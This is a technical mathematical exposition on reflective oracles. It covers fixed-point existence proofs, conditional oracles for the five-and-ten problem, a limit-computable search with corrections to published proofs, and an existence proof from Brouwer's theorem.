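If the scores are a player's payoffs in a game, the reflective distributions are exactly the game's correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each player what to do, and no player can gain by disobeying. The set of correlated equilibria is convex and compact, but *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2010) shows that its extreme points can be very complicated.

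### The set of reflective distributions as a function of θ

Let the scores depend continuously on a parameter θ in ℝᵏ, and let R(θ) be the set of reflective distributions for that θ. The theorem is that R(θ) is nonempty and convex for every θ, and that R has a closed graph. A set-valued map with these properties is often called a Kakutani map.

To show that R(θ) is nonempty, it is enough to consider distributions under which the answers to different queries are independent. Each of these is a point in a product of simplices, with one simplex for each machine. A set-valued map sends each point to the set of points that give positive probability only to answers with the highest expected score. Expected scores are polynomials in the answer probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem gives this map a fixed point, as it did for finitely many ordinary queries. Under the fixed-point distribution, conditioning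 on O(M) = a does not affect the other answers, and M's scores depend only on those. So a still has the highest expected score, and the distribution is reflective.

For convexity and the closed graph, we can multiply the reflection condition by the probability of the answer a. A distribution μ is reflective if and only if, for every machine M and all possible answers a and i to its query,

Σ_O μ(O) · [O(M) = a] · (sₐ(O, θ) − sᵢ(O, θ)) ≥ 0,

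where the square bracket is 1 if O(M) = a and 0 otherwise. If a has probability 0, the sum is 0 and the inequality holds automatically. Each inequality is linear in μ, so averages of solutions are solutions, and R(θ) is convex. The left side is continuous in θ and μ together, so the inequalities also survive limits, which gives the closed graph.

This allows a second fixed-point argument. Suppose θ ranges over a compact convex set, and a Kakutani map g assigns to each distribution μ the set of parameters that are acceptable responses to it. Then the map that sends (θ, μ) to g(μ) × R(θ) is also a Kakutani map, so it has a fixed point (θ, μ), where θ is an acceptable response to μ and μ is a reflective distribution for θ.

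### One parameter, with one query and with two

With one query, the scores can depend only on θ. Let the answer 0 score 1/2 and the answer 1 score θ, and let x be the probability of the answer 1. The two inequalities are

x · (θ − 1/2) ≥ 0 and (1 − x) · (1/2 − θ) ≥ 0.

So R(θ) contains only x = 0 when θ < 1/2, only x = 1 when θ > 1/2, and every x in [0, 1] when θ = 1/2. No continuous function can pick an x from R(θ) for every θ, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't require one. If θ also depends on x through θ = 1 − x, the combined map has the fixed point θ = x = 1/2.

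A second query can recreate V's circularity without direct self-reference. Let machines G and H each make a query in which the answer 0 scores 1/2 and the answer 1 scores (y + 2θ)/3, where y is the oracle's answer to the other machine's query. If the answers are independent, the solutions are the same as for V. Each machine gets the answer 1 with the same probability, which is 0, 3/2 − 2θ or 1 over the same ranges of θ.

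With a shared table, the oracle can flip one coin and give both machines the same answer. If the answer is 1, y is certainly 1, so the answer is correct when θ ≥ 1/4. If the answer is 0, y is certainly 0, so the answer is correct when θ ≤ 3/4. Between these values, a coin with any bias gives a reflective distribution. The bias 2θ − 1/2 rises continuously from 0 to 1 over this range, which was impossible with independent answers. The rule θ = 0.9 − 0.8x, which had no solution before, now gives θ = x = 1/2.

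The solutions with independent answers are still reflective, so using a distribution allows the machines to coordinate but doesn't ensure that they will.

Taylor conjectures that approximately reflective distributions for a finite set of queries can be found in polynomial time, perhaps by reducing the problem to finding approximate correlated equilibria, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist. With n yes/no queries there are 2ⁿ tables, so solving the linear inequalities directly is practical only for small n. The reduction looks straightforward if the scores are quick to compute and the error is averaged over the answers, because the definition already describes a game with one player for each machine. But with averaging, an answer with a tiny probability could be badly wrong and add little to the error. Taylor also expects the definition to extend to infinitely many machines and to machines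 that may not halt, but does not work this out.

### Cooperative oracles and a curve of strategies

The theory of cooperative oracles began in strategy space, where a point consists of a mixed strategy for each player, without an oracle. In *Cooperative Oracles*, each player has a utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their utilities are 2q − p and 2p − q. If neither player will cooperate with a higher probability than the other, the fair sets overlap only where p = q. Both utilities then equal p, so the Pareto-optimal choice is for both to cooperate.

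*Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* adds a third player who has no actions and whose utility is minus the sum of the other two. This makes every outcome Pareto optimal, because any gain for the first two players is a loss for the third. A stratified version of Pareto optimality avoids this by ignoring losses to spectators, meaning players whose utility depends on the game but who cannot affect it.

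Scott Garrabrant started the series but later stopped working on the subject and pointed to Diffractor as the person continuing it. A published proof sketch extends the existence result from strategies to oracles. It argues that there is a reflective oracle that, for every finite set of players, is a limit of reflective oracles that are stratified Pareto optimal for all of those players. It is harder to start from an equilibrium in strategy space and find a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. A theorem covers this for finite games, but it requires each player's strategy to be a continuous function of the other players' strategies, which excludes exact best responses. In Matching Pennies, for example, a best response jumps from one action to the other when the opponent's probability of playing heads passes 1/2.

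At exactly 1/2 every mixture is a best response, and we might hope to get all of them by varying the oracle's answer at the threshold. This works if the player asks once and plays the opposite of the answer. But it can fail if the player asks twice. Suppose player A flips a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle about (A, 1/2). If the answer is 0, B plays move 3. If it is 1, B asks again and plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. When the oracle answers 1 with probability x, B plays the three moves with probabilities

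(x², x(1 − x), 1 − x).

For x = 1/2 this is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and for x = 1 it is (1, 0, 0). Their average is (0.625, 0.125, 0.25). To play move 1 with probability 0.625, B needs x = √0.625, or about 0.791, but then the other two probabilities are about 0.166 and 0.209. So B's possible strategies form a curve that is not convex, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply to them.

The example rules out one way of proving the theorem for finite games without continuity, in which the choice of oracle supplies the convex set of responses. The convex set could instead come from the oracle's freedom over machines that never halt, but this does not describe a player who actually makes a move. Whether the theorem holds without continuity remains open. Drawing a single table for all calls would make B's set of strategies convex, because B's two answers would always agree and the probabilities would be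 (x, 0, 1 − x). But it would also change the game, since B could never play move 2 and different players' answers could be correlated.

### Conditional oracles and the five-and-ten problem

Evidential decision theory ranks an agent's actions by their expected utility conditional on the agent taking them. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain to take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability 0, and its conditional expected utility is undefined. An oracle that can answer arbitrarily when the expected utility is undefined may rate the $10 as worse, and then the agent does take the $5. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor rules out this outcome with a limit argument.

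Take a finite set of machines that always halt with output 0 or 1. A conditional oracle is a table of definite answers to questions about four machines, m, n, m′ and n′, which ask whether P(m = 1 | n = 1) is greater than P(m′ = 1 | n′ = 1). Let Q be a distribution over these tables, with m and n running on the same table. Q weakly leads to another distribution Q′ if Q′ always gives the answer 1 when

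P(m = 1 and n = 1) · P(n′ = 1) > P(m′ = 1 and n′ = 1) · P(n = 1)

under Q, and always gives the answer 0 when the inequality is reversed. This form avoids dividing by zero, but if P(n = 1) = 0, both sides are 0 and there is no constraint.

Let the 10 have utility 1 and the 5 utility 0, and let s be the probability that the agent takes the 10. The agent asks whether the 10 has the higher conditional utility and takes it if the answer is 1. The left side is s(1 − s) and the right side is 0. If s is strictly between 0 and 1, the answer must be 1, so the agent always takes the 10, which contradicts s < 1. But s = 0 and s = 1 are both consistent, so the weak condition still allows the agent to take the 5 every time.

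Taylor therefore restricts the graph of this map to distributions Q that give every table positive probability, then adds the limit points. For each such Q, s is strictly between 0 and 1, so the answer must be 1. The answer must also be 1 in the limit, even at s = 0, so s = 1 is the only solution.

The closure of the graph may assign non-convex sets, so Taylor takes the convex hull of each set. The following example shows that this step is necessary, which Taylor had not proved. Let n and m each output the oracle's answer to a separate question, and let r = P(m = 1 | n = 1). Two further questions are whether r is above 1/3 and whether it is above 2/3. If n never outputs 1 under Q, then nearby distributions that give every table positive probability can have any r between 0 and 1. A small r gives the answers (0, 0) and a large r gives (1, 1). At r = 1/3 the answers can be a mixture of (0,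 0) and (1, 0), and at r = 2/3 a mixture of (1, 0) and (1, 1). But no r allows an even mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the set of limits is not convex.

A distribution is reflective if it lies in the convex hull assigned to it. Taylor proves that one exists by checking the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem:

- The sets are nonempty. Mix Q with a small amount of a distribution that gives every table positive probability, choose a distribution that the mixture weakly leads to, and let the added amount shrink to zero. By compactness, some subsequence of the chosen distributions converges.
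- The graph stays closed after taking convex hulls. In d dimensions, Carathéodory's theorem writes each point of a hull as an average of at most d + 1 points of the original set. Along a convergent sequence, we can choose a subsequence for which these points and their weights also converge.

Taylor also proves that every reflective distribution satisfies the weak condition, and that the agent in the five-and-ten problem always takes the 10. For more than two actions, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of two-way choosers, which works in one example with three bills but can fail in others. Suppose the first chooser either takes utility 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between utilities 1/2 and 1. The second may choose 1/2 if, in the nearby distributions, choosing 1 usually coincides with the first chooser taking 0. That combination has probability 0 in the limit but still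 affects the decision.

Taylor asks whether the set of reflective conditional distributions is convex. It need not be, and the truth-teller is a counterexample. This machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above that of a fair coin, and outputs the answer. Conditioning on a machine that always outputs 1 makes this a valid query for a conditional oracle. As before, the answer 1 can only have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Both 0 and 1 occur, because the map sends distributions with value 0 to distributions with value 0, and likewise for 1, so Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point in each set. Averaging these two fixed points with weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives a distribution that isn't reflective, because its probability for the answer 1 is not one of the three possible values. So although taking convex hulls makes the map's values convex, its set of fixed points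 need not be convex.

Taylor also leaves open whether reflective conditional distributions exist for infinitely many machines. The definition would have to change, because infinitely many yes/no questions have uncountably many possible tables of answers, and no distribution can give all of them positive probability. One could require every combination of answers to finitely many questions to have positive probability. The closed-graph proof would also need a replacement for Carathéodory's theorem, which bounds the number of points needed in a convex combination only in finite dimensions.

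## A search that converges to a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proofs show that a reflective oracle exists but give no procedure for finding one. As Wyeth and colleagues note, it seemed that the probabilities obtained from such an oracle might not even appear in the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard scale of how uncomputable a problem is. In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which puts it near the bottom of that scale. A program can print an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value for each answer probability, but the program gives no indication of how close the current guess is. Strategies built from the oracle are also limit computable. For example, every computable environment with several agents has limit-computable strategies that are each optimal given the others.

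The program searches through finite tables of rounded answer probabilities and backtracks when a finite computation shows that a table is wrong. Leike and colleagues present this as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. The search is explicit, but the proof that it never runs out of tables relies on the fixed-point theorem to show that a reflective oracle exists.

### Partial oracles and truncated runs

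All the queries can be put in a computable list q₁, q₂, and so on. A partial oracle of level k is a table that assigns to each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1. Level 1 has one query, whose entry can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Level 2 has two queries with five possible entries each, which makes 25 tables. Level k has (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ tables, which comes to 729 at level 3 and more than 39 million at level 5.

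To test a table, the program runs machines with it. An ordinary run won't do, because the machine may never halt, it may ask a query that isn't in the table, and the entries are only rounded values. The program therefore uses a truncated run, which lasts at most k steps and ends without output if the machine asks a query outside the table. If the machine asks a query with entry x, the run continues with

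- answer 1 with probability x − 2⁻ᵏ, and
- answer 0 with probability 1 − x − 2⁻ᵏ,

where a negative number counts as 0. With the remaining probability, the run ends without output. The margin 2⁻ᵏ comes from Wyeth and colleagues. Leike and colleagues subtract half as much, which causes a problem discussed below.

Pₖ(M = 1) and Pₖ(M = 0) are the probabilities that the truncated run outputs 1 and 0. If every entry is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true answer probability of some oracle O, each possible series of answers is at most as likely in the truncated run as in a real run with O. Pₖ(M = 1) and Pₖ(M = 0) are therefore lower bounds on the real output probabilities.

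A table of level k is partially reflective if, for each of its queries (M, p),

- Pₖ(M = 1) > p implies that the entry is 1, and
- Pₖ(M = 0) > 1 − p implies that the entry is 0.

A program can check this exactly. It runs finitely many machines for k steps each, goes through every combination of coin flips and answers, and adds up rational numbers.

The lower bounds guarantee that the check never rejects a correct table, meaning one obtained by rounding the first k answer probabilities of any reflective oracle to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. If Pₖ(M = 1) > p, then P(M = 1) > p too, so the oracle always answers 1 to (M, p), and the rounded entry is still 1. The same reasoning applies to output 0. A wrong table may pass for a long time because some machine has not yet run for enough steps to produce its output.

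The search works because the definition of a reflective oracle constrains an answer only when some output probability exceeds a given number. If it does, a long enough finite run will confirm it. Finite runs could not, in general, confirm a condition that depended on a machine never halting.

### The liar at the first three levels

Let q₁ be the liar's query (L, 1/2), with entry x, and suppose for simplicity that L needs only one step to make its call and output the opposite answer. Then Pₖ(L = 1) = 1 − x − 2⁻ᵏ and Pₖ(L = 0) = x − 2⁻ᵏ, again with negative values replaced by 0. If Pₖ(L = 1) is above 1/2, x must be 1 to pass, but it is below 1/2. If Pₖ(L = 0) is above 1/2, x must be 0 to pass, but it is above 1/2. So x passes exactly when it is within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/2.

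| Level | Margin | Possible entries | Entries that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | all multiples of 1/8 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 |

At level 1, the truncated run loses so much probability that it can't rule out any entry. At level 2, an entry of 0 would make L output 1 with probability at least 3/4, which is inconsistent with an answer of 0. Three entries pass at each level, and they converge to 1/2. If L took ten steps instead of one, every entry would pass until level 10.

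### Extension and backtracking

A table of level k + 1 must also extend a table of level k, meaning that their entries for the first k queries differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Each old entry can therefore stay the same or move one step up or down on the finer grid, while the entry for the new query can be anything. For the liar, the entry 1/4 at level 2 can only lead to 3/8 at level 3, because 1/8 and 1/4 fail the check. The entry 1/2 can lead to 3/8, 1/2 or 5/8.

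The search starts with a table of level 1 and repeatedly moves to a partially reflective extension of the current table. If the current table has no such extension, the search goes back and tries the next option.

The search can reach a dead end. Let q₂ be (L, 1/4), with entry y. A reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query, since L outputs 1 with probability 1/2. But at level 2 the table with x = 1/2 and y = 0 passes, because P₂(L = 1) is 1/4, which is not above the threshold. At level 3, moving to x = 3/8 or staying at x = 1/2 raises P₃(L = 1) above 1/4. The check then requires y = 1, but y can be at most 1/8. The search can still move to x = 5/8, where P₃(L = 1) is exactly 1/4. At level 4 the liar's first query forces x down to 9/16, which makes P₄(L = 1) equal to 3/8. Now y must be 1 but can be at most 3/16, so the search has to return to level 2 and choose a different y.

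An entry below 1 can never return to 1, because if it is at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ at level k, it is at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ at the next level. Similarly, an entry above 0 can never return to 0. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. If the search has given a query about this machine an entry below 1 when the answer should be 1, no check on the machine can detect the mistake before level one million. The search must then undo its choices back to the level where the entry first fell below 1.

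The search always gets out of a dead end. Each table has finitely many extensions at the next level. By König's lemma, an infinite tree with finite branching has an infinite branch, so a table without an infinite chain of acceptable extensions has only finitely many acceptable extensions in total. The search exhausts them and moves on. If some infinite chain exists, the table at level 1 eventually stops changing, then the table at level 2 does, and so on.

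The program's guess for a query is its entry in the deepest table reached so far. Once the table at level k is final, later changes to each of its entries add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ, so all later guesses are within 2⁻ᵏ of the limit. The program cannot determine when a table is final. If it could compute a bound on the waiting time, it could compute the oracle to any accuracy, but Leike and colleagues point out that reflective oracles are not computable.

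The order in which the search tries entries can affect which oracle it finds. If the truth-teller's query (T, 1/2) is first in the list and T also needs only one step, the entries that pass at level 3 are 0, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 and 1. These are already at or near the three consistent values, 0, 1/2 and 1. A search that tries small entries first settles on 0, while one that tries large entries first settles on 1.

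### Why the limit is reflective

Let O be the oracle whose answer probabilities are the limits of the entries. Suppose P(M = 1) > p when M runs with O. As in the shorter proof without eval, runs of some fixed length already give output 1 a probability above p, and these runs involve only finitely many queries. As k grows, the entries for these queries converge to the answer probabilities of O, and the margin 2⁻ᵏ shrinks to zero, so Pₖ(M = 1) > p for all large enough k. The check then requires the entry for (M, p) to be 1 in all those tables, so the limit O(M, p) is also 1. The argument for output 0 is the same.

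Leike and colleagues instead argue that Pₖ(M = 1) never falls from one level to the next and that it converges to P(M = 1) from below. Reflectivity doesn't require this much, since it is enough for Pₖ(M = 1) to end up above p.

### Adding cutoffs and more symbols

The oracle that this search finds need not be a step reflective oracle, because no check ever constrains the answers about the looping state Z. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to step reflective oracles with any finite output alphabet. Their tables have a separate entry for each symbol, and the check includes some further conditions for each machine:

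- For each symbol, the entries never increase as the threshold rises, and at most one of them is strictly between 0 and 1.
- For each symbol, take the highest threshold with entry 1, or 0 if there is none. These numbers add up to at most 1.
- For each symbol, take the lowest threshold with entry 0, or 1 if there is none. These numbers add up to at least 1.

Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c. A table that has 1 for all three symbols at threshold 0.4 fails the check, because the cutoffs must add up to at least 1.2. A table that has 0 for all three at threshold 0.2 also fails, because the cutoffs add up to at most 0.6.

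Every rational threshold eventually enters the list, so for each symbol, the highest threshold with entry 1 and the lowest with entry 0 approach the same number, which becomes the cutoff. The only possible exception to the pattern of 1s and 0s is an entry strictly between 0 and 1. Such an entry can never return to 0 or 1, so it stays at the same threshold from then on, and that threshold must be the cutoff. The last two conditions carry over to the limit, so the cutoffs add up to exactly 1. For two symbols, this gives a limit-computable oracle of the stricter kind that Kusum uses.

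### Small errors in the published proofs

The published versions contain several slips, none of which invalidates the result. The most substantial is that Leike and colleagues define the truncated run with a margin of 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is too small for their claim that output probabilities never fall from one level to the next. For example, suppose a machine asks a query and outputs the answer, and the entry for the query goes from 1/2 at level 2 to 3/8 at level 3. With their margin, the probability of output 1 falls from 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 to 3/8 − 1/16 = 5/16. With a margin of 2⁻ᵏ, it stays at 1/4. The proof of the claim uses 2⁻ᵏ, so the mistake is probably in the definition. Wyeth and colleagues use the larger margin in their definition.

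The same change repairs a step in the limit argument. Both papers state that each table of the final sequence approximates the limit, which by their definition means that the entries at level k are within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of their limits. The correct bound is 2⁻ᵏ. For a query about Z, the entries could be 0, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, …, which approach 1/2 but are exactly 2⁻ᵏ away from it at level k. A margin of 2⁻ᵏ covers this distance, so the truncated probabilities remain lower bounds.

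The theorem also holds with the smaller margin. Rounding a reflective oracle still gives tables that pass, because rounding moves each entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The argument above that the limit is reflective works for any margin that shrinks to zero.

Neither paper specifies what to do when x − 2⁻ᵏ is negative. The obvious reading is to treat it as 0. Otherwise, the supposed lower bound can exceed the true value. Suppose a machine asks the same query twice and outputs 1 if both answers are 1. If the entry is 0 at level 3, multiplying the "probabilities" gives (−1/8)² = 1/64, although with an oracle that always answers 0 the machine never outputs 1.

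Both papers also state that there are exactly two partial oracles of level 1, but the binary version of Leike and colleagues has three, with entries 0, 1/2 and 1. In the version with several symbols, each symbol has its own entry, so an alphabet of d symbols gives 3ᵈ tables, or nine for two symbols. A search that combined the wrong count with the smaller margin would fail, because once L has had time to produce its output, that margin accepts only x = 1/2 for the liar. An entry that starts at 0 is at most 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ at level k, and one that starts at 1 is at least 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, so neither would ever pass.

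Leike and colleagues describe the tables as forming a tree, but one table can extend several others. For example, an entry of 1/4 at level 2 extends both 0 and 1/2 at level 1. Wyeth and colleagues instead describe the tables as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. They add that after exploring all of a table's extensions, the search need not return to that table. The original argument for finite backtracking still works because only finitely many paths lead to each level.

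### Is the proof constructive?

Everything above depends on the existence of an infinite chain of partially reflective tables, each extending the one before. Leike and colleagues build the chain from a reflective oracle, which exists by a theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues. They round the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8, and so on.

Each rounded table passes the check, as shown earlier, and extends the previous table. This is because the two roundings of a number differ by a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ that is at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻², so the difference is either 0 or 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. For the machine D, whose answer probability is 1/√2, the first four entries are 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 and 11/16.

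The program never uses this oracle, and anyone could write it without knowing the fixed-point theorem. But if there were no reflective oracle, the program would try finitely many tables, reject them all and stop. The search argument shows that a reflective oracle exists if and only if there are acceptable chains of every finite length. This reduces an infinite problem to a series of finite ones but doesn't solve them all. A program can find a chain of length 5 or 50, but finitely many such searches can't prove that there are chains of every length.

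*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis from November 2016, replaces the phrase "constructive proof" with "a new proof" of existence, but the argument is the same. The lemma about the infinite chain again begins by taking a reflective oracle from the earlier theorem. According to a footnote, Fallenstein sketched the proof and Leike developed it. The thesis also repeats the smaller margin and the count of two.

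Wyeth and colleagues also take their chain from a step reflective oracle, which they first obtain from the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem. They claim only that a limit-computable oracle exists, and the search establishes this. Kusum likewise cites Fallenstein and colleagues for existence and the two later papers for limit computability.

The word "constructive" would be questionable even if the infinite chain came from somewhere else. In constructive mathematics, giving a real number normally means giving approximations with known error bounds, and the search provides no such bounds. König's lemma, which guarantees that the search converges, is also not constructively valid in general, because it establishes that an infinite branch exists without providing a way to follow it. The infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, however, can be avoided. The search needs only finite chains of every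 length, and Brouwer's theorem in finitely many dimensions supplies them.

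## A proof from Brouwer's theorem and a limit

Brouwer's theorem on finite-dimensional cubes is enough to prove that reflective oracles exist. The published proofs that cover all queries use fixed-point theorems for set-valued maps, so the argument below is derived from standard tools instead of taken from one of those proofs. It replaces the jump in the correct answer with a steep slope and finds a consistent table for finitely many queries at a time. It then takes a limit in which the list of queries grows and the slope becomes vertical.

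### A slope in place of the jump

We list all the queries as (M₁, p₁), (M₂, p₂), and so on. At level k, a table x assigns an answer probability to each of the first k queries, so it is a point of the cube [0, 1]ᵏ. Truncated runs work as in the search, except that the i-th query gets the answer 1 with probability exactly xᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The search subtracted a margin to allow for rounding, but no margin is needed here because the entries can be any real numbers in [0, 1].

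Let P₁(M) and P₀(M) be the probabilities that the truncated run outputs 1 and 0. A run makes at most k calls, all to queries on the list, so both are polynomials in x₁, …, xₖ. In effect, truncation turns any finite list into a closed and bounded one. The price is some missing probability, 1 − P₁(M) − P₀(M), which belongs to runs that produce neither output in time. Half of it goes to each output:

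q(M) = (P₁(M) + 1 − P₀(M)) / 2.

This is the midpoint of the interval from P₁(M) to 1 − P₀(M). Now let ε = 1/k, and let the new answer to a query (M, p) be

1/2 + (q(M) − p) / (2ε),

replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1. The new answer is 1 when q(M) is at least p + ε and 0 when q(M) is at most p − ε. In between, it rises in a straight line. Polynomials and this clipped line are continuous, so the rule is a continuous map from [0, 1]ᵏ to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem some table is left unchanged.

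The liar with threshold 1/3 had no fixed point when a fair coin settled every tie. Under the new rule, ignoring truncation, x must equal 1/2 + (2/3 − x)/(2ε), so x = (2 + 3ε)/(3 + 6ε). This is about 0.639 for ε = 0.1 and 0.663 for ε = 0.01, and it tends to the correct value, 2/3, as ε goes to 0.

### The machine that asks twice

The machine D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², and its only consistent answer probability at threshold 1/2 is 1/√2. Setting truncation aside again, the fixed-point equation is

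x = 1/2 + (1/2 − x²) / (2ε),

or x² + 2εx − ε − 1/2 = 0. Its positive solution is x = √(ε² + ε + 1/2) − ε.

| ε | x | q(D) = 1 − x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 0.704 | 0.504 |
| 0.001 | 0.7068 | 0.5004 |
| limit | 0.7071 | 0.5 |

For small ε, the error in x is about 0.29ε. The last column approaches the threshold, but x doesn't approach 1/2. Whenever an answer probability x at a fixed point lies strictly between 0 and 1, the equation rearranges to

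q(M) = p + ε(2x − 1).

The value of x therefore depends on the distance from q(M) to the threshold divided by ε, and this ratio can converge while the distance goes to zero. The proof doesn't need a tie rule that specifies the value 0.7071 in advance.

Truncation affects D only at low levels. If D's query is on the list but D can't yet finish in the time allowed, both outputs have probability 0, so q(D) = 1/2 and the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin. Once D has time to finish, the table's values are exact, with ε = 0.1 at level 10 and ε = 0.01 at level 100.

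### Taking the limit

For each level k, we choose a table x⁽ᵏ⁾ that is a fixed point at that level. These tables need not converge. From level 3 on, the truth-teller T has time to finish, and the rule leaves O(T, 1/2) unchanged if it is 0, 1/2 or 1, so its value in the chosen tables could alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

But there are only countably many queries and machines, and the answer probabilities and the values q(M) all lie in [0, 1]. The diagonal argument that proved the Hilbert cube compact therefore gives a subsequence of levels along which the answer probability for every query and q(M) for every machine M converge. Let O be the oracle whose answer probabilities are these limits. It remains to show that O is reflective.

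Suppose that P(M = 1) > p when M runs with O. As in the earlier limit arguments, there is an n such that M outputs 1 within n steps with probability above p. This probability is a polynomial in finitely many answer probabilities, which converge along the subsequence to those of O. So there is a fixed δ > 0 such that the polynomial is above p + δ at all late enough levels.

When k is at least n and the list contains all the relevant queries, the truncated run includes all these short runs, so P₁(M) > p + δ. Since P₁(M) + P₀(M) ≤ 1, q(M) ≥ P₁(M). Once 1/k is also below δ, q(M) > p + ε, so the fixed-point equation makes the answer to (M, p) exactly 1. The answer remains 1 at every later level of the subsequence, so O(M, p) = 1.

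The other condition follows in the same way. If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then at late levels P₀(M) > 1 − p + δ for some δ > 0. So q(M) ≤ 1 − P₀(M) < p − δ, and the answer is 0 as soon as 1/k < δ.

The proof never needs P₁(M) to converge to P(M = 1), which may fail when M can run for ever.

### The limits of q are cutoffs

Write q*(M) for the limit of q(M) along the subsequence. If p < q*(M), then q(M) exceeds p + 1/k at all late levels, so the answer to (M, p) is 1. If p > q*(M), the answer is 0 by the same reasoning. The argument about short runs also gives

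P(M = 1) ≤ q*(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

So O is a step reflective oracle with cutoffs q*(M). Christiano's early proposal, in a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's 2014 post about truth predicates, was an oracle that takes a machine and a whole number n and returns a rational number within 1/n of this interval. A program with access to O can compute such a number by repeated halving.

Because q(M) splits the missing probability equally, some machines have their cutoff at the midpoint of their interval. One such machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loops, and its cutoff is 0.4. Another is the machine W, which repeats the query (W, 1/2) until the answer is 0 and then outputs 1. If a truncated run has time for k calls, and each call returns 1 with probability x, then P₁(W) = 1 − xᵏ, P₀(W) = 0 and q(W) = 1 − xᵏ/2. At the level 10 fixed point, x ≈ 0.979 and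 q(W) ≈ 0.596. At level 100, x ≈ 0.9998 and q(W) ≈ 0.51. In the limit x = 1, W never halts, and its cutoff is 1/2.

The pattern fails if W's threshold is changed to 3/4. For the fixed-point equation to hold at high levels, q(W) must be close to 3/4, so xᵏ must be close to 1/2. The truncated runs then halt in time and output 1 about half the time, however large k is. But x still tends to 1, so with the limit oracle the machine never halts, and that half of the probability is lost. The machine's interval is [0, 1] and its cutoff is 3/4.

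Every reflective oracle must always answer 1 to this machine's query, for the same reason as with W, but a cutoff of 1/2 would require the answer 0 at threshold 3/4. So no step reflective oracle divides the probability of running for ever equally for all machines, and no other proof could have restored the midpoint.

The proof also works if we replace the equal split with q(M) = P₁(M) + w · (1 − P₁(M) − P₀(M)) for any weight w between 0 and 1, and the weight may differ from machine to machine. The state Z, which loops without calling the oracle, has P₁(Z) = P₀(Z) = 0 at every level, so its cutoff equals its weight, which is 1/2 under the equal split. Many of the step reflective oracles give Z a different cutoff, so they are not limits of this kind unless we change the weights.

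### Several symbols

For an alphabet of d symbols, let P_α(M) be the probability that the truncated run outputs α, and let

q_α(M) = P_α(M) + (1 − Σ P_β(M)) / d,

where the sum runs over all the symbols, including α. With d = 2, this is the earlier formula. The new answer to a query (M, α, p) uses q_α(M) in place of q(M), and nothing else in the construction changes.

At every level, the numbers q_α(M) add up to 1. There are finitely many of them, so their limits also add up to 1. Each limit is at least P(M = α), so the limits meet the conditions that Wyeth and colleagues require of cutoffs. Their proof has to confine eval to a simplex and check that the map never leaves it. This proof defines q_α by a formula instead of making it a coordinate of the space, so the space can remain a cube. With typed alphabets, the formula applies within each type, where d is the number of symbols of that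 type.

Suppose a machine outputs a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and loops with the remaining probability of 0.4. Adding a third of 0.4 to each output's probability gives cutoffs of about 0.333, 0.433 and 0.233.

The self-referential machine E from the three-symbol example behaves less predictably. Write x and y again for the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to its queries about a and b. E loops with probability (1 − x)y, so

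q_a = (1 − x)(1 − 2y/3) and q_b = x + (1 − x)y/3.

The only consistent solution is x = 0 and y = 1, with all three cutoffs equal to 1/3. At ε = 0.01, the smoothed equations give y = 1 and x = 3ε/(1 + 6ε), or about 0.028. In the limit, E loops with probability 1. When all the looping probability was assigned to c, the three cutoffs were also 1/3, but E halted with probability 2/3.

### Finite chains for the search

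The search of Leike and colleagues needs chains of partially reflective tables of every finite length, and a single Brouwer fixed point can also supply a chain of any given length. Fix a length n. There are finitely many tables at levels 1 to n, and a program can compute all their truncated output probabilities, including margins, as exact rational numbers. An answer is forced when the probability of output 1 exceeds p or the probability of output 0 exceeds 1 − p. Let δ be the smallest amount by which any of these probabilities exceeds its bound, and choose a level K ≥ n with 1/K < δ.

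We take a fixed point of the smoothed map at level K and, for each k up to n, round its first k entries to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Each table extends the previous one, as it did when we rounded a true oracle. Suppose that, under the table at level k, a machine M outputs 1 with truncated probability above p. By the choice of δ, that probability is at least p + δ. This margin makes the truncated probability a lower bound on P₁(M) at level K, so q(M) is above p + 1/K. The fixed point therefore has the entry 1 at (M, p), and so does the rounded table. The same argument applies to output 0.

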